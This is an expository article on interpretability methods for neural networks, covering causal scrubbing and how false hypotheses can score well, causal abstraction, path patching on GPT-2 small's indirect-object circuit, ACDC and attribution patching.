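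However, an answer can change without changing the loss. Suppose the model wrongly adds 1 instead of 2. If scrubbing replaces a last number of 1 with −1, the answer goes from 1 too high to 1 too low. The size of the error is 1 either way, so comparing losses doesn't reveal the change, even on that single input.

Another commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, without using the labels. For a language model, one could average the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, over the inputs. One could also keep the usual loss function but treat the original model's outputs as the correct answers.

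Scheurer and colleagues thought this would improve on most metrics, but they blamed cancellation mainly on averaging and expected that it could still occur. The commenter replied that the problem is what researchers average. Two networks can have the same average error against the labels while giving very different answers. But the distance between their outputs is positive on any input where they differ and never negative, so differences on separate inputs cannot cancel out.

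This argument is right about differences in output, but an explanation can match the output and still be incomplete. Suppose two components each add the same amount to the answer and a third subtracts that amount. An explanation that mentions only one of the first two reproduces the output exactly but misses the other two components, which cancel each other. Another proposed remedy for cancellation is to choose the worst permitted swaps instead of random ones.

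Causal scrubbing can easily be adapted to compare results input by input, because the comparison is independent of how the algorithm selects its replacements. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, noted that the related methods they examined measure an error on each input before averaging, which is stricter. Redwood's researchers told Scheurer and colleagues that they had started looking at losses on individual inputs as well.

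The main objection is that this comparison also penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce harmless noise. A network may store several features in the same neurons, where they interfere and shift its outputs slightly at random. An explanation that leaves out the interference won't reproduce those shifts, and a direct comparison of outputs will count each one as an error. A defender of the average loss argued in the comments that understanding such noise would not help predict whether the network's main mechanism will work on new data. Redwood had given a similar reason for preferring average loss, pointing out that comparing full outputs would require explaining the behaviour of even an untrained network with random weights.

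The commenter who had proposed comparing outputs disagreed. If a hypothesis implies that a change to the network has no effect, but the outputs change, the hypothesis is wrong. Allowing researchers to dismiss the difference as noise would also make it easier to defend spurious explanations. A mechanism that makes no net difference on one dataset may also matter on another. For example, a network might contain many checks for exceptions that rarely come up in a narrow test set. An explanation that omitted them could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the network would generalise badly.

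The example with the added 2 supports this last point. If the final number ranged from 0 to 9 like the others, the model would still have an average error of 2, but the scrubbed loss under the hypothesis that it ignores the final number would be about 3.7. The same false hypothesis about the same model would therefore get a perfect score on the original data and fail on the new data. Comparing outputs directly would have shown that the hypothesis was false using only the original data.

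The noise objection still applies when the goal is only to explain an average, since a large difference in outputs could come from interference that nobody needs to understand. Later work on ablation uses both approaches. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures how close an ablated model stays to the original model's predictions, and describes closeness to the correct labels as a common alternative. Researchers using causal scrubbing can calculate both from the same runs. If the average loss barely changes but many individual outputs do, they can check the affected inputs to see whether the changes are random or follow a pattern that the hypothesis doesn't account for.

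## How false explanations can score well

Causal scrubbing breaks every relationship between activations that a hypothesis leaves out. Some of these relationships worsen the model's performance, so breaking them improves it. A scrubbed model can therefore do as well as the original even if the hypothesis missed something important. When Redwood Research published the method, it described several ways in which a false or incomplete hypothesis could benefit from this. These are separate from the cancellation that Scheurer and colleagues later found.

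An undeserved gain in score does the most harm when it goes unnoticed. Researchers would be suspicious of a score of 120%, but they could miss an undeserved gain of 20 points in one part of an explanation if it cancels a loss of 20 points in another.

### Leaving out a component that holds the model back

A model may rely on a rule of thumb that works on some inputs and fails on others, and use other components to limit its effect. For example, GPT-2's circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence contains heads that copy the right name to the output, and "negative name mover" heads that lower that name's probability. If copying works on every test sentence, the negative heads only make the predictions worse. A hypothesis that omits them lets causal scrubbing scramble their output, and the scrubbed model then gives the right name a higher probability than the original model does.

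Suppose a model chooses between two names, and its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is its margin in favour of the right name. Copying heads add 3 to the margin, negative heads subtract 1, and a component that nobody has noticed adds 1. Suppose also that a component contributes nothing to the margin when it runs on an unrelated sentence. With a margin of zero as the baseline, the scores are:

| Components in the hypothesis | Margin | Loss | Loss recovered |
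|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Copying heads and the unnoticed component | 4 | 0.018 | 105% |
| Copying heads only | 3 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Copying heads and negative heads | 2 | 0.127 | 88% |

The hypothesis that mentions only the copying heads gets a perfect score even though it omits two of the three components. Comparing outputs input by input wouldn't reveal the omission, because the margin is 3 either way. Adding a true claim about the negative heads lowers the score to 88%, which shows that something else is missing.

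### Shrinking the noise

To study interference between features that share neurons, Chan and colleagues considered a toy model in which one neuron represents two independent features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the neuron squares a weighted sum of them, its output is

(*cx*₁ + *dx*₂)² = *c*²*x*₁² + *d*²*x*₂² + 2*cdx*₁*x*₂

The last term is the interference. A researcher can treat it as a separate node and claim that it carries no useful information, so the algorithm replaces its value with the value from another random input. The errors now fall on different examples but are about as large on average, and the loss hardly changes. Chan and colleagues thought this was the right result because the model does tolerate the interference. If the model were compensating for it, scrubbing would break the compensation and the loss would rise.

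The problem arises when a hypothesis splits the noise into pieces that the algorithm can draw from different inputs. The variance of a sum is

Var(*A* + *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) + 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

and drawing *A* and *B* separately removes the covariance. Take a noise term with a variance of 4 and split it into two equal halves. Each half has a variance of 1, and so does their covariance, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the halves come from different inputs, the total is only 2. With four quarters, it is 1. Under squared error, this noise would then add 1 to the loss instead of 4, although nobody has learned anything about the model.

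By default, the algorithm draws a node's unimportant inputs together, which blocks the simplest version of this. But it draws important inputs separately, so a hypothesis can get the same benefit if it includes a claim about each piece. Experiment 3c on the parenthesis checker got its unearned improvement this way.

### Smuggling in the right answers

Chan and colleagues also designed a task in which a false hypothesis makes a model look far better than it is. Each input is a number and a mode, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. The model must give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number. Anyone who can't compute the hash has only a 50% chance of guessing the bit correctly.

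| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | +10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes. In easy mode, a guess is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points on average, so the model guesses. In hard mode, a guess would be worth (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its overall average is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the *correct answer* in hard mode. This hypothesis has only one node after the input, so the algorithm may replace any input with any other for which the hypothesis gives the same bit. If zeros and ones are equally common among both the guesses and the correct answers, half of these replacements are easy inputs and half are hard.

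1. Take a hard input whose correct answer is 1. Half the time, the replacement is another hard input, and the model answers "I don't know" for 0 points. The other half, it is an easy input on which the model guesses 1. That is the right answer to the original question, so it earns 10 points. The average is 5.
2. Take an easy input on which the model guesses 1. Half the time, the replacement is a hard input, and the model scores 0. The other half, it is another easy input on which the model guesses 1, so the answer is the same as before and is worth 0.5 on average. The overall average for easy inputs is 0.25.
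3. Across both modes, the scrubbed model averages (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real model's score.

The network contains no information about the hash, but the interpretation does. The algorithm uses the interpretation to pick a replacement, and that choice passes the right answer to the output.

A jump from 0.25 to 2.625 would show that the hypothesis is false, because the hypothesis implies that scrubbing should not change the average. But suppose the model also earned 2.375 points per round through another skill, which the hypothesis wrongly left out as irrelevant. Scrubbing would destroy that skill, but the smuggled answers would add the same number of points, so the average would stay at 2.625.

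A hypothesis can also go untested because the dataset has no other matching input to swap in. Redwood Research gave the example of text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one sequence on the web fits. If a hypothesis uses such a detailed feature, the only permitted replacement for an input is the input itself, so the test leaves the activation unchanged. Researchers could avoid this if they could generate matching inputs instead of searching the dataset for them.

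### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

In each of the first three cases, the hypothesis omits a relationship that would have made the scrubbed model score worse. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed letting an adversary add whatever structure changes a hypothesis's score the most. If no addition changes the score much, the hypothesis probably covers what matters. They credited this idea mostly to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to reason about neural networks with arguments that fall short of proof.

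The adversary writes its additions as a second hypothesis, and a *join* combines this with the original. The join permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. An equivalent construction gives the two interpretations the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the join then holds the pair of values from the corresponding nodes in the two originals.

In the guessing game, the adversary can propose that the model's output depends on the mode. Under the join, a replacement must then match the original input in both bit and mode. Hard inputs are replaced only by hard inputs and score 0, while easy inputs are replaced only by easy inputs with the same guess and score 0.5. The average falls from 2.625 to its true value of 0.25. For the copying heads, the adversary would add the negative heads. For the divided noise, it would have the algorithm sample the pieces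 together.

Joins don't catch every false hypothesis, though. They miss one about Scheurer and colleagues' program, which adds up a list and then wrongly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number, 1 or −1, doesn't matter. An adversary can add a claim that divides the inputs into groups and forbids swaps between them, but within any group, replacing 1 with −1 is exactly as likely as the reverse, so the average error is still 2.

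A stronger adversary can choose the worst permitted swaps instead of drawing them at random. Here it would always use 1 as the last number. The error would be 2 when the real number is 1 and 4 when it is −1, for an average of 3, which exposes the hypothesis as false. In the discussion of the synthetic programs, Shlegeris at first thought choosing the worst set of swaps was equivalent to an adversarial join. Another commenter pointed out that replacing every interchangeable value with a single worst one can be harsher than any join.

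Scheurer and colleagues thought that scoring a hypothesis by its worst case would avoid the problem in their main examples but give less information about *how* wrong the hypothesis is. An exactly true hypothesis would pass, since all its swaps are harmless, but a nearly true one could score very badly because of a few unusual inputs. The published explanations of trained networks are nearly true at best. Other researchers later ran adversarial tests on published circuits.

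### Why the check falls short of proof

Chan and colleagues had considered whether causal scrubbing could work like a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a mathematical argument only if every step is valid, and concluded that it couldn't. No later argument can overturn a proved theorem, but an explanation of a network is *defeasible*, meaning it can be reasonable given current knowledge and still fail when someone points out another mechanism. In the copying example, the first explanation looks complete until someone mentions the negative heads.

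They suspected that no efficient algorithm could reject every false explanation, and that the problem is probably NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They didn't offer a proof, but this suspicion led them to look for a weaker standard, in which an explanation has to survive a search for objections.

Chan and colleagues left two parts of this proposal unsolved. One is how to handle a researcher and an adversary who represent the network as incompatible graphs. A researcher might write an MLP's output as an estimate plus a remainder, while the adversary groups the same computation into nodes that cut across both terms. Both representations are allowed, but there may be no way to combine them into a single graph. Chan and colleagues called this a pretty bad problem because their own experiments depended on such rewrites.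 ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

The other question is how to reward specific explanations. Joining hypotheses can only forbid swaps, so repeated joins push a hypothesis towards the empty claim that everything matters. Chan and colleagues suggested limiting how far each hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the scrubbed inputs, but they hadn't worked this out. They also expected the process to produce explanations that people couldn't understand, though many of the uses they had in mind don't require human understanding.

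Redwood also experimented with a generalised version of the method, in which a hypothesis can make some swaps more likely than others instead of only permitting or forbidding them. This version would allow swaps between nearly equal values and let researchers search for hypotheses by gradient descent. But there were several ways to define the union of two such hypotheses, and it wasn't obvious which was most principled.

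### Scrubbing as a prediction

A few months after publication, Shlegeris regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to compute a strong prediction. The prediction is that making every permitted swap at once won't change the average output. Shlegeris called it "particularly aggressive" but wasn't sure it was always the most demanding one available.

On this view, a good score is evidence for a hypothesis, as any successful prediction is. The evidence is weaker the more likely a false hypothesis would have been to make the same prediction. Like the synthetic programs, the constructed examples can't show how often false hypotheses score well.

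In practice, causal scrubbing has been difficult to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* splits it into two conditions and reports that, in early experiments, even one of them was much harder to satisfy than a test based on mean ablation. Someone who writes one hypothesis and runs one test is unlikely to find a loophole by accident. The risk is greater when an optimiser searches thousands of hypotheses for the highest score, because it will exploit loopholes even if nobody intended it to. Redwood hoped to use causal scrubbing in such searches.

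### Comparison with causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues test whether an explanation is a causal abstraction of a network, meaning that changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. The experimenter then makes the corresponding change in the explanation and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the outputs agree.

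These interventions can change the answer, and the explanation has to predict the change. Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. A commenter asked whether it could also include swaps that should change the model's behaviour, and one of the researchers replied that this might be a good idea. The concern, however, was that such swaps could put the model in states so unusual that a correct hypothesis would fail.

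The interchange test easily rejects the false hypothesis about the guessing game. On a hard input, the explanation outputs the correct bit but the network outputs "I don't know", so they disagree even without an intervention. Causal scrubbing never compares the explanation's output with the network's.

Causal scrubbing can be the stricter test, however. In their 2023 comparison of these methods, Jenner and colleagues described a network with five identical nodes. Each node checks whether a number is above 10, and the network returns the majority answer. A false explanation assigns different jobs to the nodes:

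- Nodes 1 and 2 check whether the number is at least 5.
- Nodes 3 and 4 check whether it is outside the range from 5 to 10.
- Node 5 checks whether it is above 10.
- The output is "true" if at least four nodes are true.

The explanation gives the right answer for every number and still holds under any intervention on a single node. In the network, the other four nodes still agree and form a majority. In the explanation, a number above 10 leaves at least four nodes true, and any other number leaves at most three. The explanation would therefore have passed early versions of the interchange test, which changed only one node at a time.

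Suppose the dataset contains only the numbers 1, 7 and 18, and the algorithm scrubs the network on 18. Nodes 1 and 2 may each run on 7 or 18, which are both at least 5. Nodes 3 and 4 may each run on 1 or 18, which are both outside the range. Node 5 can run only on 18. Each of the first four nodes is true half the time, and at least two of them must be true for a majority, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. The network therefore gets 18 wrong almost a third of the time, and causal scrubbing rejects the explanation. Later versions of the interchange test, which change several nodes at once, also reject the explanation.

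Treeification makes causal scrubbing stricter in another way. Suppose component B sends its output both to C and directly to D, and C also feeds D. Changing B in the ordinary network changes what both C and D receive. The treeified model has two copies of B, so C can receive B's activation from one input while D receives it from another. If C also receives the output of an earlier component A, which can run on a third input, then D's result depends on three inputs at once. No set of interchange interventions on the ordinary graph can produce that mixture. However, the number of paths, and so the computing time, can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

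One commenter on the comparison saw treeification as making hypotheses more expressive rather than making the test stricter. It lets a researcher claim that B's output matters to C but not to D, which they couldn't do if C and D had to receive the same activation.

### Checking one step at a time

Jenner had proposed a third approach, locally consistent abstractions. It uses an explicit map that translates each component's activation into a value in the explanation. Researchers usually have to learn this map from data. They then check, separately for each step, that running the network and translating the result gives the same value as translating first and running the explanation.

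The three approaches disagree about some simple cases:

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node just stores all the information it receives | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| It includes an invented mechanism that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| The network averages two copies of a mechanism, and the explanation mentions one | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |

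The first two methods don't detect the invented mechanism because they measure only the final output. The third doesn't detect the missing copy because one copy is enough to calculate the answer, and the method doesn't test what happens further on when the copies disagree.

Checking single steps also prevents small errors from building up. Jenner and colleagues imagined a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, and an explanation that does the same with 32-bit numbers. The error at each step is small, but after enough steps the two simulations diverge completely, and the explanation would fail a test of the final output. Which result is more useful depends on whether the goal is to understand how the network calculates or to predict its output.

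Jenner and colleagues concluded that probably none of the three practical tests is strictly harder to pass than another. A full causal abstraction would pass both the interchange test and the local test, but checking for one requires comparing every intermediate value. They weren't sure that a stricter test is always better, because it may also require larger explanations.

In their 2025 account of the theory, Geiger and colleagues described how little causal scrubbing establishes within their framework. The algorithm uses the explanation only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the explanation itself, so no change in the explanation corresponds to a change in the network. They could represent the procedure with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether scrubbing has taken place. A perfect score shows that the switch makes no difference to performance,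 but it doesn't answer what most researchers want to know, which is whether a component plays the role of the variable matched to it.

### When the map does the work

False explanations can also score well in causal abstraction. Networks often spread a feature across many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations and then look for the feature in the result. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this transformation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Because different inputs produce different activations, each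 layer keeps all the information in the input, and a complicated enough transformation can rearrange that information to suit any algorithm.

They also found such maps in practice. They trained a flexible map to align Pythia language models with an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. The models had random weights and couldn't do the task, yet interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. An untrained network has no such algorithm, so the map must have supplied it. On a simpler task, comparing whether two pairs of items match, accuracy on an untrained network was above 80%.

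Sutter and colleagues studied interchange interventions. Causal scrubbing, unlike their method, doesn't train a map, but it lets researchers redraw the network in any way that preserves its output. They could therefore insert a reversible function followed by its inverse and treat the transformed values in between as nodes, so causal scrubbing is probably open to the same abuse.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the general result but requires assuming that networks store features linearly. Testing on new data is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map for the indirect object task failed to generalise and accuracy was low.

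*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the framework in this way. It accepts that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives an experimenter full control over the network's behaviour, but it denies that this always explains anything. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two facial expressions match, and then compare the two results. If the child has a general idea of sameness, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that fits only the original cases would not predict this.

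Even with a fixed and sensible map, accuracy on outputs can miss errors. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty measures on systems with known explanations, such as logic circuits, a simulated gas and a computer processor. They also built six pairs of subtly different explanations, one valid and one invalid. Interchange intervention accuracy distinguished only two of the pairs. Their own measure, which also compares intermediate variables, distinguished four pairs when they left alone the parts of the system that were irrelevant according to the explanation, and all six when they disturbed those parts too. Causal scrubbing already resamples everything the hypothesis omits, but it doesn't check intermediate variables.

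An average can also hide where an explanation fails. An accuracy of 90% could mean that failures are scattered across inputs or that the explanation is completely wrong on one kind of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes checking pairs of inputs individually and looking for the regions of the input space where every interchange works.

Rare errors of this kind can be detected, but they take more tests. Méloux and colleagues tested a false explanation of small transformers built to rank the numbers in a list. The explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens one time in ten for a list of ten distinct numbers. They calculated that detecting the error with 95% power takes about 2.5 interventions per item in the list, or 25 for a list of ten, and their measurements closely followed this trend. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare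 the error was, not on the size of the transformer. But their measure takes the map between network and explanation as given, so it doesn't rule out a map complicated enough to perform the network's computation itself.

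## Path patching and automated circuit discovery

Causal scrubbing can test what information a component represents. Most researchers who study circuits have tested simpler claims about which components and connections a model needs for a task, using path patching or algorithms that automate similar experiments. Several people who developed causal scrubbing also worked on these methods: Shlegeris co-wrote the paper that introduced path patching, Goldowsky-Dill generalised it, and Garriga-Alonso helped develop ACDC, the best-known of the algorithms.

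### The indirect object task

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it with unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

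They measured performance by logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

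A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry out this procedure.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
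| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

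### How path patching isolated the heads

A head can influence the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Ablating the whole head mixes the two effects. Path patching separates them by changing what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. The receiver can be the model's output or the queries, keys or values of a later head.

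The experimenter also needs a second sentence that lacks the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues used the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its activation from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its original activation and let the MLPs respond to the change.
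3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

The other heads are frozen, so the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. If the logit difference falls sharply, the model relies on those paths.

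Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct route from each head to the output. Replacing three heads, the name movers, greatly lowered the logit difference, and replacing two others, the negative name movers, raised it. They then patched routes into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching routes into the values of those heads identified duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching routes into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

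### Routes without contents

Path patching shows that a route matters, but not what information travels along it. The S-inhibition heads might pass the name movers either the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (where "John" first appeared). Patching in activations from a prompt with three unrelated names destroys both signals, so the logit difference would fall in either case.

Wang and colleagues needed a separate experiment to tell these apart. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which they had changed only the name signal, only the position signal, or both. The results roughly fit

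logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other person, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

Causal scrubbing would build such a test into the hypothesis. If someone claimed that these heads carry only the position, the algorithm could replace their outputs with those from any sentence with the same position and different names. In this experiment, that swap lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, so the claim would have left almost a third of the effect unexplained. With path patching, researchers have to think of this test themselves. In a separate check that the name movers copy, researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens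 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of routes. They patched every route that should be unimportant under a hypothesis and checked whether the output stayed the same, rather than patching one route and looking for damage. They described this as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing.

A well-chosen second input can still reveal something about what an activation contains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of a numerical range, such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it completes with a number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 82.5% when they corrupted the input to head 5.6 with noise, but only to 88.0% when they gave the head its activation for a different number. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. This fits their guess that the two heads help the model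 recognise that a number came before the hyphen, whichever number it was.

This version of path patching tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so it can miss other paths that duplicate them. For example, if a network takes a majority vote among identical components, a hypothesis that names only just over half of them gets a perfect score, because the resampled components can never outvote the rest.

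### An 87% score and a failed completeness test

To test the whole IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLPs intact. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A smaller circuit, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1, so the scores alone would favour it even though it omits two types of head the researchers had found in the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also pointed out that differences can cancel out in this measure because it compares two averages.

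Wang and colleagues knew that matching the model's performance was not enough to validate a circuit, because of backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers, these backup heads took over the copying, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that dropout during training had led the model to compensate for missing parts. This self-repair makes circuits hard to find by ablation.

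They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still perform alike. If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit omits, the circuit will fail while the full model still performs the task. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, produced only small gaps between the two. But although the intact circuit nearly matches the intact model, a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed several types of head and had no obvious interpretation.

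Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Shlegeris later recommended this kind of practical test, although Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

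### ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated these experiments with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, and how finely to divide the model into nodes.

ACDC takes four inputs: a computational graph *G* of the model, a set of prompts that produce the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. It then works as follows:

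1. Start with a subgraph *H* that contains every edge of *G*, and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from the original ones, using the average KL divergence. Remove the edge permanently if

   KL(*G*, *H* without the edge) − KL(*G*, *H*) < τ

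   and restore it otherwise.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node towards the input.

The output is the set of edges that remain. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the algorithm removes it. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence from 0.23 to 0.30, the algorithm keeps it. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so small increases can add up.

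The order in which ACDC removes edges can also matter. Conmy and colleagues considered a component that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, this is an OR. When both are 1, removing *x* leaves the output at 1, so ACDC discards that edge. Removing *y* as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge, and the resulting circuit includes only one of the OR's two inputs.

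### Results on known circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's output with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. One of these circuits, in GPT-2 small, completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, all of them in the published circuit, and recovered all five of the circuit's component types.

On the IOI task, an ACDC run with threshold τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The nine included name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with many heads outside the published circuit.

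The researchers summarised performance across thresholds using the area under the ROC curve. This is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the published circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods they had adapted. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to choose which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by their gradients.

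| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an argument name in Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Completing a year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |

These results depend on using KL divergence. When ACDC instead used each task's own measure, such as logit difference, its score fell to 0.461 on the years task and 0.589 on the indirect-object task, which is close to guessing. Helpful edges raise the logit difference and harmful ones lower it, so ACDC removed the negative name movers at every threshold. The results also depend on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted inputs.

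The published circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included too many. In the Python task, ACDC found a head missing from the evaluated circuit, and the researchers who had traced that circuit by hand later added the same head to improve its performance. A 258-edge circuit from ACDC also matched the model better than their 464-edge version, with a KL divergence of 0.33 compared with 0.83.

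A more independent check was to run the methods on networks with scrambled weights, which can't do the task and so have no circuit to find. Both older methods sometimes found subgraphs of these networks that partly imitated the trained model, while ACDC seemed less prone to this.

### How ACDC relates to causal scrubbing

In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a search over subgraphs that uses causal scrubbing to test each one. Each subgraph is a hypothesis, and ACDC removes an edge if the hypothesis without it isn't much worse. The search is computationally feasible because it considers only a narrow class of hypotheses, in which each path either matters or doesn't. A node that matters is treated as having a different value for every input, so its activation can't be swapped for one from another input. All the nodes that don't matter take their activations from the same second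 input.

They see the two methods as complementary. ACDC can do a coarse first search, and causal scrubbing can then test a detailed hypothesis that also specifies what each node represents. Between the two steps, someone still has to propose features for the nodes that ACDC keeps.

### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches at once. If an edge carries the value *e* on the original prompt and *e*′ on the corrupted one, and *L* is the performance measure, then

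change in *L* ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

This approximation uses the slope of *L* at the original activation *e* and assumes that it stays constant up to the corrupted activation *e*′. One forward pass on each prompt gives both activations for every edge, and one backward pass gives every slope.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of this estimate and kept the highest-ranked ones. Their method matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

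The estimates themselves were poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. A method can therefore agree well with published circuits while giving poor estimates for individual patches, which is another reason to be careful about treating those circuits as the correct answer. Syed and colleagues got better results by using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

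The approximation fails completely where the slope is zero. In the OR example, a small change to either input has no effect when both are 1, so both edges score zero and the method misses the whole mechanism. KL divergence has zero slope for every edge, because it is at its minimum when the model is unchanged, so Syed and colleagues had to use the task-specific measures.

Later versions try to reduce these errors. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes one that integrates gradients instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

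### Computing costs

| Method | Purpose | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Test a hypothesis about routes and features | Part of a run for each path in the treeified hypothesis |
| Path patching | Test a set of routes | Activations from only two inputs per test |
| ACDC | Search for a circuit | One test per edge, so up to about 33,000 for GPT-2 small |
| Attribution patching | Rank every edge | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

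The number of paths in a model grows much faster than the number of edges. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer. Over 12 layers, that gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting MLPs or token positions. A causal scrubbing hypothesis needn't distinguish all of these, and the final hypothesis for the parenthesis checker mixed at most 51 inputs. But the computation required can grow exponentially, which discourages the detailed explanations that the method was meant to encourage.

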